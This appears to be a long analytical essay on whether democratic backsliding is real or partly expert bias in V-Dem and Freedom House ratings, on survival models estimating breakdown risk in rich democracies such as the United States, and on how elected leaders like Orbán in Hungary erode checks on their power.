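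Based on the facts alone, the model predicts a fall of 0.011 in V-Dem's average, about 30 percent of the actual fall, starting five years later. For Freedom House, it predicts less than a fifth of the decline. The predicted declines are within the model's margin of error, and Weitzel and colleagues suggest that "stasis" may describe the period better than backsliding. Two of them also co-wrote the V-Dem reply, so the suggestion does not come from V-Dem's opponents.

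By 2022 V-Dem's average was 0.048 below the prediction. Weitzel and colleagues suggest that ten countries with large gaps, including Hungary, India and Turkey, account for the difference. That is unlikely, because an average gap of 0.048 across 167 countries adds up to about 8 points, and ten countries with gaps of 0.4 each would account for only half of that. Smaller gaps in many other countries must make up the rest.

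A gap of this size matters most for countries near a cutoff. If V-Dem's experts have become stricter by 0.048 for all countries, Mexico's EDI for 2025 would be about 0.52 by the old standard instead of 0.47, and Mexico could count as a democracy. Some countries that barely meet the ERT rule's threshold of 0.1 would also no longer count as autocratizing. India's decline, though, is far too large for such a shift to explain.

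Freedom House's gap is bigger, at 0.115, and Weitzel and colleagues suspect that changes in its methods are the reason. For its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, and by the 2023 edition it had 128. Its unbroken run of yearly declines starts immediately after the 2006 edition. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that Freedom House is probably not a reliable guide to change over time. A single revision could explain a break around 2006, but it could not easily explain losses that continued for twenty years.

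Most of the model's 26 facts concern elections, so it can't detect the closure of a newspaper until the closure affects a vote. Weitzel and colleagues tested the model by training it on earlier periods when democracy was spreading, and it still detected the reversals of the interwar years and the 1970s. But those reversals included many coups and abolished parliaments, which show up in such facts immediately, so the test is less reassuring about quieter methods such as closing newspapers.

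Little and Meng's index ends in 2020 and the predicted scores end in 2022, so both stop before the latest additions to V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries, including the United States. The predicted scores dipped slightly after 2017 and levelled off in the last two years of the data.

### Two explanations for the gap

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the difference between expert scores and countable facts, and build a formal model of each. In the first, all experts receive a common shock to the information they use, such as a surge of news about backsliding. The change in the average score then has two parts:

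change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the bias that experts share

Expert bias distorts the trend only if it changes over time. If experts always score countries 0.05 too low, the measured changes are still correct. But if the bias grows from zero to 0.05 over a decade, the average score falls by 0.05 even if no country has changed. V-Dem's statistical model can't remove this growing bias because it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that if all of a country's experts became stricter together, the model would probably not detect it.

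Experts could show this bias without being careless. Phones and social media make abuses easier to discover, so experts may hear about more of them even if leaders commit no more than before. Little and Meng cite Christopher Fariss's 2014 argument that human rights monitors had become better at finding abuses, which made governments' records look worse than they were. Experts' standards may also have risen, or worry about the United States may have led them to judge other countries more harshly.

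As evidence, Little and Meng show that newspapers and scholars mention democratic backsliding far more often than they used to. This is weak evidence because coverage would also grow if backsliding had increased. Knutsen and colleagues add that the number of ten-year declines in V-Dem's data began to rise around 2000 and rose faster after 2010, while academic mentions surged years later.

Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, suggests why people might overestimate the danger. Coups and stolen elections are easier to picture than ordinary politics, and people tend to judge vivid events as more likely. Bad news also holds attention better than good news. Finally, people may assume that a sign common in failing democracies makes failure likely wherever it appears. Most people with a persistent cough don't have throat cancer, even though many people with throat cancer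 have such a cough. Would-be autocrats attack the press, but so do many politicians in democracies that survive.

Treisman presents these as hypotheses and offers no evidence that they explain today's alarm. They also apply better to forecasts of collapse than to V-Dem's ratings, since V-Dem's experts report conditions such as how much a government censors the media, rather than estimate the chance of a coup. Treisman also shows that alarm can be badly timed. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested that democracy might soon disappear in the West, and over the next ten years the number of democracies grew by 35.

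In Little and Meng's second model, a leader chooses between blatant violations, which anyone can count, and subtle ones, which only experts are likely to notice. Leaders might turn to subtle methods because the penalty for being seen as undemocratic has risen, or because they have become better at them. Either change could lower expert scores relative to countable facts. But a higher penalty should also reduce the total number of violations, and leaders who had become better at subtle methods should win elections more often and by larger margins. Little and Meng find no such increase in victories and little evidence that penalties have risen. They conclude that bias among experts probably explains at least part of the gap.

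That conclusion assumes that incumbents are about as popular as they used to be, apart from any cheating. Little and Meng acknowledge that if governments have performed worse in office, honest elections would remove more of them, so a flat rate of defeat could mean that manipulation is keeping some of them in office. They know of no evidence on this point. Knutsen and colleagues add that autocrats learn to avoid whatever outsiders count. A ruler who once claimed 90 percent of the vote may now settle for 55 percent, which makes the winner's vote share a poorer guide to whether the election was fair.

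### Whether V-Dem's experts have become stricter

Knutsen and colleagues searched V-Dem's data for signs of shared pessimism, which they call "bad-vibes bias". They argue that this bias should lower scores fairly evenly across countries. Instead, 32 countries had a statistically significant fall in their EDI between 2012 and 2022, 11 had a significant rise, and more than 100 had neither. Scores for freedom of expression fell much more often than scores for elections.

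They also checked whether experts had gone back and lowered old ratings that they had come to see as too generous. On the 23 expert-coded questions behind the EDI, fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had revised any rating since 2019, and the revisions did not tend to lower scores. Finally, they reasoned that a shared bias would make countries' scores move together, but found that yearly changes have become more varied across countries.

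These results make a large bias unlikely, but they are weak evidence against a bias of 0.05. A uniform reduction of 0.05 would be smaller than Mexico's margin of error, for example, so a country like Mexico would be counted as having no significant change. An expert who has gradually become stricter may rate new years more harshly without going back to change earlier ratings. The check on variation can't detect a uniform bias, because subtracting the same amount from every country's score lowers the average but doesn't change the spread.

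*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) used 19 waves of surveys of academic experts on American democracy and found no sign that experts with more interest in taking part were more pessimistic. Little and Meng welcome this work but argue that none of the tests available in 2024 addressed the bias they had proposed, in which everyone's standards shift over time.

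In response, a group of V-Dem researchers ran an experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working that year, and 88 percent believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world carries over to judgments about single countries, the first group should rate its own countries lower.

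Experts rated the change in democracy in their own country from 0 (declined substantially) to 1 (improved substantially). The first group averaged 0.31 and the second 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The survey also asked about the trend in local restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with democracy. Thinking about world democracy first lowered experts' rating of that trend from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant difference.

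Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their view of the state of the world from affecting their judgment of the subject they know best. But gloom did affect answers about restaurants, an unrelated subject, and the estimated effect for democracy is also negative. Its margin of error runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants remains possible. The treatment was also mild, because both groups had lived through the same decade of bad news and a single question could add little to it.

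The study also compared experts' opinions with the ratings they had given. On the questions behind the LDI, experts' views of their own country were linked nearly twice as strongly to their ratings as their views of the world were. Between 2012 and 2023, ratings of their own country fell by about 0.045 more, on a 0 to 1 scale, among experts who saw "substantial decline" worldwide than among those who saw "no change". That difference is small, but so is the gap that needs explaining, at 0.048. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a change in the rating on a single question doesn't change the EDI by the same amount. The influence may also run the other way, if experts who see their own country decline come to think that the world is declining. Even so, a bias too small to matter for any one expert's ratings could matter for the world average.

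Replacing the experts with AI does not solve the problem. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) reports that two language models, given V-Dem's questions, largely agreed with the experts for many countries. But language models are trained on journalism and scholarship, so their answers could reflect the same mood as the experts' answers.

### Telling bias from quiet erosion

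None of the replies disputes that incumbents lose elections about as often as they did twenty years ago. Little and Meng ask why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights. The experts may be giving countries lower scores even though little has changed. Leaders may be attacking institutions more often, and voters may be punishing them for it. Or incumbents may have become less popular and would be losing more often if competition were fair. A flat rate of defeat is consistent with all three explanations, so more years of the same data would not show which is right.

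A better test would hold the facts constant and see whether the ratings change. V-Dem could do this with its anchoring vignettes, which describe invented countries. If experts in 2026 rate the same vignettes more harshly than experts did in 2016, standards have risen. V-Dem could also use ratings from newer recruits. In 2020, it began asking new recruits who rate recent years to rate selected earlier dates too, going back to 1900. A recruit who rates 2005 and 2025 in the same month is likely to apply similar standards to both. If recruits' ratings show a smaller decline between those years than the ratings other experts made year by year, the difference would roughly measure how much standards have drifted.

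Neither test would show whether experts with steady standards are now hearing about more abuses. Checking that requires counting the abuses themselves, in every country and by the same rules each year, from records whose coverage has not grown. Little and Meng suggest starting with state ownership of the media and attacks on judicial independence. *From Text to Events* (Wilson, Martin-Morales and Nelson, 2026) uses language models to extract nearly 200,000 events from Freedom House's reports for 1990 to 2024, and links each one to its source passage. This makes the evidence much easier to check, but if Freedom House's analysts have become more attentive, that will also have raised the number of events.

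V-Dem's scores are harder to trace to particular facts. Levitsky and Way (2024) complain in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* that only the experts know which events led them to a rating, so nobody else can replicate it or prove it wrong. Maerz and Weidmann propose in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* that experts be given a referenced summary of the facts for each country and year, and verify it as part of their work.

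Records like these could help distinguish real erosion from stricter scoring by experts. If the erosion is real, expert scores should have fallen mainly in countries where governments have closed newspapers, purged courts or prosecuted opponents. Incumbents there should also become harder to defeat over the next few elections than equally popular incumbents elsewhere. If the experts have become stricter, scores should also have fallen in countries where governments have done none of these things, mostly on the questions that require the most judgment, and incumbents there should be no harder to defeat than before.

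## The case that rich, long-standing democracies almost never fail

The worldwide decline may have little bearing on the prospects of Denmark or the United States, even if it is as large as V-Dem's scores suggest. Most democracies that break down are poor, young or both. Political scientists who study how long democracies last have concluded that rich, long-standing ones almost never fail. One well-known estimate put the risk of breakdown in the United States below 1 in 3,000 a year.

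### Income and age

In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, the year before a military coup there. As Kaufman (2025) summarizes their explanation in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, a party in a rich society does better by competing for a bigger share of the wealth under democratic rules than by trying to take all of it, because it would lose a lot in the attempt.

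According to Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, Levitsky and Way emphasize that development spreads power. A rich country has large private companies, a big middle class and big cities, all with their own resources, so it is harder for a leader to control everything. This doesn't apply to rich oil states, where wealth and power are concentrated, and researchers usually exempt them from the rule.

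In 2015 Milan Svolik showed that a democracy's chances of survival also rise sharply after about 20 years. Treisman (2021) found in *Is democracy in danger?* that 73 percent of the breakdowns in Polity's data, and 65 percent of those in V-Dem's, happened in countries with less than 20 years of democracy and an income below $10,000 per person.

Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, studied 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They estimated the chance that an average democracy of the early twenty-first century would last 20 years at different income levels, excluding oil wealth. The chance was slightly better than one in three at $1,000 per person, 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. They also found that democracies have been slightly safer since 2000. The yearly chance of a military coup fell by 0.9 percentage points, while the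 chance of a takeover by an elected leader rose by 0.6.

Freedom House's Free rating has also been fairly durable. Eleven countries that were Free in 2005 were not Free in 2025, a loss of about 0.7 percent a year, not counting any country that lost the rating and then regained it.

### How Treisman's model works

To estimate the risk in each country and year, Treisman had to combine income and age with other influences. His 2021 draft describes the method, and he published the final article in 2023.

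Treisman uses several definitions of failure so that the results don't depend on one set of raters. A democracy breaks down if its Polity score falls below 6, if V-Dem moves it from a democratic category to an autocratic one, if Freedom House stops rating it Free, or if the Lexical Index stops counting it as an electoral democracy.

Treisman then fits a survival model, the kind of model that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. It follows each democracy until it breaks down or the data run out. Countries that are still democracies at the end also count as evidence, because they have lasted at least that long. In simplified form, the model is:

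hazard rate at age t = (λ × p × t^(p − 1)) × effect of income × effect of growth × other effects

The part in brackets is a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change steadily as a democracy ages. The number λ sets the overall level of risk. The risk falls with age if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1. The other terms raise or lower the risk according to the country's circumstances.

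Treisman reports these effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the number you multiply the risk by when a predictor rises by one unit, so a ratio below 1 means lower risk.

| Predictor (one-unit increase) | Polity | V-Dem | Freedom House | Lexical Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, 2.7 times as high | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Economic growth, one percentage point | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
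| One more past breakdown | 4.35 | 2.87 | not significant | not significant |
| More democratic neighbours | 0.91 | not significant | not significant | 0.76 |

The model uses the logarithm of income, so one unit means an income 2.7 times as high. In the Polity column, doubling a country's income cuts its risk by 35 percent. A recession that takes growth from 3 percent to −7 percent multiplies the risk by 2.3.

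The effects also multiply. A democracy with an income of $40,000 and no past breakdowns has about a tenth (0.43 × 0.23) of the risk of an otherwise identical democracy with an income of $10,000 and one past breakdown.

Years of democracy also lower the risk in all four columns, but the Weibull curve already allows for age, so those ratios show its full effect only when read together with the curve. The model includes each country's latest democracy score because a country close to the threshold needs a smaller drop to fall below it. Presidential systems made no significant difference.

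In a version with more predictors, income inequality made no significant difference either, and income stopped being significant. Rich countries nearly always have capable governments, so it is hard to tell from the model which of the two protects democracy. Treisman notes that a forecast doesn't need to separate them. That is reasonable for next year's forecast, but the distinction could matter over decades, because a government can wreck its civil service much faster than a rich country becomes poor.

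Treisman tested the approach by using only income and state capacity, with data up to 1999, to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. The predicted and actual numbers were close on three measures: 22 and 22 for Polity, 24 and 22 for Freedom House, and 30 and 31 for the Lexical Index. Treisman concludes that almost all of the recent deterioration follows from the low incomes and new institutions of countries that became democracies after 1974.

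V-Dem's data fit that conclusion less well, because they show 40 breakdowns, compared with 19 predicted. Its experts may have become stricter, or they may be detecting something that income and state capacity don't predict. When Treisman added growth and measures of democratic fragility, the V-Dem prediction rose to 46, but similar additions made the Polity and Lexical Index versions predict too many failures.

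### The estimate for the United States

In a 2018 article on the website Good Authority, Treisman used Polity's data to estimate that the chance of democratic breakdown in the United States in 2016 was less than 1 in 3,000. The estimated risk was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972, the year before Augusto Pinochet's coup. No democracy had ever failed when its estimated risk was as low as that of the United States.

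The 2021 draft has newer estimates on all four measures, based on the latest data then available, which end in 2018 for Polity and by 2020 for the others.

| What would count as failure in the United States | Yearly chance | About |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House stops rating it Free | 0.006 | 1 in 170 |
| V-Dem classes it as an autocracy | 0.0007 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Its Polity score falls below 6 | 0.0004 | 1 in 2,500 |
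| The Lexical Index stops counting it as an electoral democracy | 0.0000002 | 1 in 5 million |

Treisman calls a change to authoritarianism extremely improbable on every measure. He rightly warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, since the highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest.

The Freedom House figure is also less reassuring than the others. Treisman counts 22 losses of Free status between 2000 and 2018. With roughly 87 Free countries at a time, about 1.3 percent lost that status each year, so the 0.6 percent annual risk for the United States is only about half the average. Losing the Free rating is milder than the end of democracy, but it would matter to someone relying on a country's freedoms.

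Treisman also calculated that the American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year, using Polity's measure of democracy, or 42 percent, using V-Dem's, to raise the country's risk of democratic breakdown to Chile's level in 1972. Even then a breakdown would be unlikely, because Chile's estimated risk was only 11 percent.

The model includes income, growth and history, but not who is close to power or what they intend to do with it. In the draft, Germany's risk in 1932 is roughly 5 percent, about half of Chile's 11 percent. By then the Nazis were the largest party in the German parliament, and an informed observer could reasonably have put the danger much higher. The model's estimate is best treated as a base rate for countries like the United States.

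### Few comparable cases

Even as a base rate, the American figure is extrapolated from poorer and younger democracies. Leaving out foreign occupations, Treisman finds no breakdown in any country with an income per person above about $26,000 or more than 52 years of democracy. In 2018, the United States had an income per person of $55,000 and, by Polity's count, 218 years of democracy.

There isn't enough history to check that estimate directly. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 7,500 country-years without a failure to rule out a yearly risk above 1 in 2,500 with 95 percent confidence. Treisman's entire Polity sample, including poor and young democracies, has 3,656. If 1,000 of those came from rich, old democracies and none of them failed, that would rule out only a yearly risk above about 0.3 percent, which is low but more than seven times Treisman's estimate. Even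 that overstates the strength of the evidence, because successive years in the same country are not independent.

Polity classified the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman excludes this case, arguing that the decision contradicted Polity's own criteria and past practice, but accepts that a very rare event could have occurred. He may well be right about the coding, since V-Dem still classified the country as a democracy that year and Freedom House still rated it Free. But if a model makes an event look almost impossible, any report of that event will look like a mistake, which makes it hard for evidence to count against the model.

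The model omits polarization and the erosion of democratic norms, which the people most worried about American democracy tend to cite. Treisman considered V-Dem's measure of polarization but found it unreliable. On that measure, the United States was more polarized in 2020 than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide.

Treisman also re-examined the evidence that attitudes toward democracy affect whether it survives. A study of 20 Latin American countries by Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán had linked breakdowns to hostility to democracy among political leaders and groups. Treisman found that this result depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where radical armies that favoured dictatorship were mostly to blame. In a much larger set of countries, falling public support for democracy predicted lower V-Dem scores in electoral democracies but not in liberal ones. There is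 therefore little evidence that eroding norms bring down rich democracies, although so few have failed that there is little evidence for any explanation of how they fail.

Another concern is that past breakdowns were often coups, whereas the main danger now comes from elected leaders. Treisman therefore ran the model separately for each type of breakdown. Higher income significantly reduced the risk of both types on Polity's and the Lexical Index's measures, but neither effect was significant on Freedom House's.

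### Hungary and the income record

Hungary is the richest country to have stopped being a democracy by V-Dem's measure, with an income per person of about $26,000 in 2018. It is also the richest to have lost Freedom House's Free rating. Whether it is an exception to Przeworski and Limongi's rule depends on how one converts Argentina's 1975 income into today's money.

Kaufman treats their figure of $6,055 as 1975 dollars, which is $35,966 in 2025 after inflation. Hungary's income was below that in 2024, at $25,703, so by this measure the rule still holds. Brownlee and Miao adjust for what money buys in each country, and find that Turkey was 70 percent richer than 1975 Argentina when its democracy ended. Hungary is richer than Turkey, so it would also be an exception if its democracy were counted as having ended. But Brownlee and Miao count Hungary among the survivors, and noted in 2022 that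 only one major research team had classified it as an electoral autocracy.

The highest income at which a democracy has failed has also risen. Treisman put it at $22,000 in 2018, and Hungary's failure had raised it to about $26,000 by 2021. A cutoff set just above the richest past failure will have a perfect record until a richer democracy fails. Treisman's model is less exposed to this problem because it treats income as a matter of degree. Hungary's failure is consistent with a low risk of failure in rich democracies, but not with the idea that countries above some income are immune. Hungary had also been a democracy for less than 30 years, so it is a better guide to Slovakia's prospects than to those of the United States.

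The United States is the richest and longest-standing country to drop out of V-Dem's top category, liberal democracy, which it lost for 2025. In Treisman's data, the previous richest was Poland in 2016, with an income of $25,000, and the previous longest-standing was Portugal in 2020, after 44 years. The United States was more than twice as rich as Poland and had been a liberal democracy since the late 1960s. Wealth and age did not prevent its drop, so the claim that they protect a country can now be made only about the lower threshold, between democracy and autocracy.

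### Surviving but getting worse

Brownlee and Miao argue that backsliding is usually not fatal. They found 30 periods of democracy between 2000 and 2019 in which a country's EDI fell by at least 0.1, and only 8 of them (about 27 percent) ended in breakdown. Of the periods without such a fall, 20 (roughly 21 percent) ended in breakdown. Backsliding looks like a poor warning sign overall, but most breakdowns happened in poor countries, where democracy can end suddenly, so the comparison doesn't show how much backsliding raises the risk in rich countries.

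The *Journal of Democracy* published several replies. In *The Danger is Real*, Mounk (2022) objects that Brownlee and Miao's survivors include Brazil, Hungary, Poland and the United States, whose troubles were far from over. Counting an unfinished episode as a survival assumes what Brownlee and Miao set out to prove. This objection is strong against their count of backsliders but weaker against a survival model like Treisman's, which treats such countries only as having lasted so far.

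The count also depends on the list of cases and the measure. In the paper on backsliding, Kaufman lists 24 cases up to 2024, drawing mainly on earlier work with Stephan Haggard. Half of them became electoral autocracies under RoW, compared with about a quarter in Brownlee and Miao's data. Kaufman accepts that rich democracies rarely collapse but considers this view incomplete because it overlooks countries that decline badly and remain democracies. Haggard and Kaufman made a similar point in a 2021 book, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratic Backsliding* (2021): "Barely surviving as a liberal democracy should not be considered an accomplishment".

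Mounk adds that backsliding does serious harm even if democracy survives. For example, Hungary's government drove out one of the country's best universities, and communal violence has risen in India. *Follow the Leader* (2022), another of the replies, accepts that rich democracies still don't collapse but argues that leaders can badly damage institutions without destroying them.

In *A Quiet Consensus*, their 2022 rebuttal, Brownlee and Miao point out that their critics generally agree that wealthy democracies endure. They maintain that their main conclusions stand, and that attention should go to the democracies in real danger, most of which are poor. Treisman also distinguishes a democracy's survival from its quality. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Stanford's summary of a 2023 talk by Treisman, reports that he considered an American breakdown extremely unlikely but further erosion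 quite plausible.

Both sides can therefore be right. The survival research is reassuring about rich countries if all someone needs from a democracy is that the opposition can still win elections, but much less so if they also need courts and the press to remain independent.

Events since 2022 have given each side some support. In Poland, an opposition coalition won the 2023 election and began repairing institutions, as Mounk acknowledges in *Is America Headed Towards Dictatorship?* In the United States, Donald Trump returned to office and V-Dem moved the country to a lower category, so Mounk was right that it was too early to treat the country as safe. But neither V-Dem nor Freedom House had recorded an American breakdown by the end of 2025. Interviewed by Gultasli in *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman reserved judgment on whether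 American democracy would defeat the challenge or slowly deteriorate.

### Whether wealth will keep protecting democracy

All these estimates assume that wealth will protect democracy in the future as it has in the past. Berman (2026), in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, gives reasons to doubt this. Postwar theorists such as Seymour Martin Lipset thought that wealth helped indirectly, by creating a large middle class, better education and more social mobility. Other scholars of the period stressed the value of cross-cutting divisions, where opponents on one issue were often allies on another. Berman argues that these conditions have weakened in the United States, where inequality has risen, mobility has fallen, and people increasingly live among others who share their politics. If these conditions protected democracy, rather than wealth itself, a country could lose that protection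 while staying rich.

Berman's main historical example is Germany. Before the First World War it was the richest country in continental Europe and had many of the world's leading universities, yet its democracy collapsed in 1933. But that democracy was only about 15 years old, and Germany was much poorer then than rich countries are now.

Germany's example raises the question of whether absolute or relative wealth protects democracies. Treisman, like Brownlee and Miao, measures income in constant dollars, so in their analyses economic growth makes every democracy safer. If wealth relative to other countries at the time matters instead, growth that all countries share would add no protection, and Germany would count as a rich country whose democracy failed.

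The evidence on inequality is mixed. Treisman found no significant link between inequality and breakdown. In the report on the United States, Kaufman also doubts that inequality explains many breakdowns, but cites research by Susan Stokes, who found a strong link between inequality and backsliding. These findings are compatible if inequality weakens democracies without usually ending them. Kaufman still expects wealth to be a major, though not foolproof, protection for American democracy.

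Treisman acknowledges that the forecasts hold only if past patterns continue. He notes that the largest racial group in the United States is expected to lose its majority in the coming decades, and that few long-established democracies have been through anything similar.

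## How elected leaders remove limits on their power, and how often democracy survives it

Models like Treisman's leave out what a country's leaders are doing. If an elected leader has begun to weaken the courts, parliament and the press, the risk to democracy is clearly higher than their estimates, but researchers disagree about how much higher. Estimates of how often democracy survives a serious decline range from one case in ten to almost three in four.

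### How executive aggrandizement works

Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) finds that open-ended military takeovers, overnight suspensions of the constitution by elected presidents, and blatant election-day fraud have all become less common since the Cold War. Executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power, has become more common, and so has manipulating elections long before anyone votes. Bermeo finds these newer methods especially hard to deal with because they draw legitimacy from the institutions that supporters of democracy have spent decades promoting.

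According to *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, elected leaders' removal of limits on their power can include taking control of the state bureaucracy, jailing political opponents and persecuting opposition parties. Bermeo distinguishes this from an "executive coup" such as the one in Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's help.

In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard (2021) and Robert Kaufman use 16 cases to explain how elected leaders succeed in removing limits on their power. Polarization comes first, because voters who fear the other side will tolerate abuses by their own. The leader also needs control of the legislature, which can pass laws and approve loyal judges and officials. Finally, the abuses come in small steps, which divide and disorient the opposition. Some opponents want to fight each step, while others think it too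 minor or too technical. By the time they agree, the leader may have replaced the judges who might have ruled in their favour.

The leader who removes limits on their power is usually a president or prime minister, but not always. Some scholars blame Peru's current democratic decline on its Congress, which has taken power from a weak presidency. Nord and colleagues count seven Peruvian presidents since 2021, and voters directly elected only one of them to the post.

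### Which institutions go first

In 1978, the political scientist Juan Linz described how earlier democracies had broken down, including those between the world wars. Extremist movements grew, governments restricted civil liberties to contain them, power then shifted to the executive, and free elections ended last. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, tested whether declines generally follow that order. They studied 69 finished declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021, using 31 of V-Dem's questions: 7 on checks by parliament, courts and other state bodies, 13 on the media and civil society, and 11 on elections and parties.

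Their method compares the questions two at a time, all scored from 0 to 4. If parliamentary oversight scores lower than the fairness of elections for most of a country's decline, they infer that oversight fell first. Repeating this for every pair gives the order in which all 31 scores fell. Checks by parliament and the courts tended to weaken first, then the media and civil society, and finally elections. A later version, *How Autocratization Unfolds*, found the same order in 63 episodes up to 2022.

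This method infers timing from the level of each score, so an institution that was weak to begin with can wrongly appear to have fallen first. If a country starts with 3 for parliamentary oversight and 4 for fair elections, and both drop by a point in the same year, oversight is lower throughout, although neither fell first. Sato and colleagues state that the method assumes a given score means the same on every question, but that assumption is hard to meet.

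The order also varies between countries. Where democracy had a longer history, the media and civil society tended to decline earlier than elsewhere, and formal checks declined later. Sato and colleagues had expected this because they reasoned that leaders who face strong courts will start with easier targets. Since 1994, both formal checks and elections have tended to decline earlier in the process than they did before.

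Declines that began with weaker oversight of the executive, a parliament less able to investigate, or a less independent election authority typically ended in democratic breakdown. But democracy survived in only 7 of the 69 episodes, so there are few survivals to compare with the breakdowns.

Attacks on the media are the most common tactic in the declines now under way, whether or not they come first. Nord and colleagues find that government censorship has worsened in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries. Repression of civil society groups has worsened in 30, up from 22 of 45 a year earlier. The independence of the election authority has declined in 25 countries and the overall fairness of elections in 20, possibly because a government can take control of the authority some time before it needs to use it.

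### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary is an example of the whole process. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament. Hungary's single-chamber parliament can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, so Fidesz could legally change almost any rule.

In Hungary, a 2010 law set up a new media regulator, and nominees of the governing party, Fidesz, took every seat on its council for nine years. In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, which took effect the following January. Parliament also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed many of the most senior ones. The European Union's top court ruled against the early retirements in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

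Parliament also rewrote the election law in 2011. The new law cut the number of seats from 386 to 199, redrew the districts and favored the largest party more than the old one had. In the 2014 election, Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 45 percent, but Fidesz kept two-thirds of the seats. It won two-thirds again in 2018 and 2022. Late in 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation.

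Each of these steps had a legal basis, and the opposition could still campaign and win some offices, but V-Dem's experts lowered Hungary's scores year after year. Its LDI fell by 0.451 between 2009 and 2025, the largest fall among the 44 declines now under way. The average fall was only 0.028 a year, which is easy to dismiss as noise in any one year. V-Dem reclassified Hungary from a democracy to an autocracy in 2018, eight years after the decline began. No single event that year explains why the change came then rather than in 2016 or 2020.

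Orbán lost the April 2026 election to the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, helped by an election system that Fidesz had designed to reward the largest party. Magyar had campaigned on fighting corruption, restoring independent institutions and recovering funds that the EU had frozen. The two-thirds majority lets the new government undo Fidesz's constitutional changes, but it also leaves the government as free from constraint as Fidesz was in 2010.

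V-Dem won't publish scores for 2026 until next year. If Hungary's EDI then rises enough to count as an episode of democratization, V-Dem will classify the country as a U-turn. Orbán's defeat shows that a breakdown by V-Dem's measure can be reversible even after eight years. Someone who relied in 2009 on Hungary remaining a democracy would have been wrong for at least those eight years, but might be right again by 2030. The defeat doesn't mean V-Dem was wrong to classify Hungary as an electoral autocracy, because governments can lose elections that they have tilted in their own favour.

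### Elected leaders and coups

To find out how often democracies end this way, Treisman examined 195 cases in which a country fell below Polity's threshold for democracy or lost Freedom House's Free rating, and recorded who was responsible. The Lexical Index already included a similar classification.

| Measure | Period | Coup | Civil war or invasion | Elected incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | From 1972 | 23% | 1% | 76% |
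| Polity | From the early 1800s | 44% | 8% | 49% |
| Lexical Index | From the early 1800s | 51% | 10% | 39% |

Much of the difference comes from the periods each dataset covers. Polity and the Lexical Index go back far enough to include the German invasions of 1940, which ended democracy in Norway, Denmark, Belgium and several other countries. They also include many more of the decades when soldiers regularly overthrew elected governments. Freedom House's shorter record gives more weight to recent events.

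The thresholds also differ. A country can lose its Free rating because its leader harasses journalists and judges, even if elections continue, but the Lexical Index records a breakdown only when a country stops meeting basic conditions such as competitive elections. Elected leaders who want to keep power usually find it safer to tilt elections than to end them, whereas a military junta normally cancels them. Counting lost Free ratings therefore captures more of the damage that elected leaders do.

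Treisman's category of incumbents also covers more than executive aggrandizement. It includes leaders who seized full power all at once. When an elected president broke the constitution and the army then stepped in, as in Panama in 1951, Treisman attributed the breakdown to the president. The share of breakdowns due to gradual aggrandizement must therefore be lower than the table's last column suggests.

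On all three measures, incumbents now end more democracies than coups do, but mainly because coups have become much rarer. Suppose coups end 3 percent of democracies a year and incumbents end 1 percent. Incumbents then account for a quarter of breakdowns. If the rate for coups falls to 1 percent, incumbents account for half, even though they end democracies at the same rate as before. Brownlee and Miao's estimates for the period since 2000 only partly fit this pattern, because the risk of takeovers by elected leaders rose, though by less than the risk of coups fell.

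Coups have since become somewhat more common again. In their commentary on the *Democracy Report*, four of V-Dem's principal investigators attribute a recent drop in the extent to which elected officials govern largely to unelected takeovers in Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan. Most of these takeovers happened after Treisman's data end. All six countries are poor, so the takeovers do not change the conclusion that an elected leader is the more likely threat in rich democracies.

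### The odds once decline begins

V-Dem's current list of countries in democratic decline includes 28 that were democracies when the decline began. Democracy has already broken down in 15 of them (54 percent). Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive.

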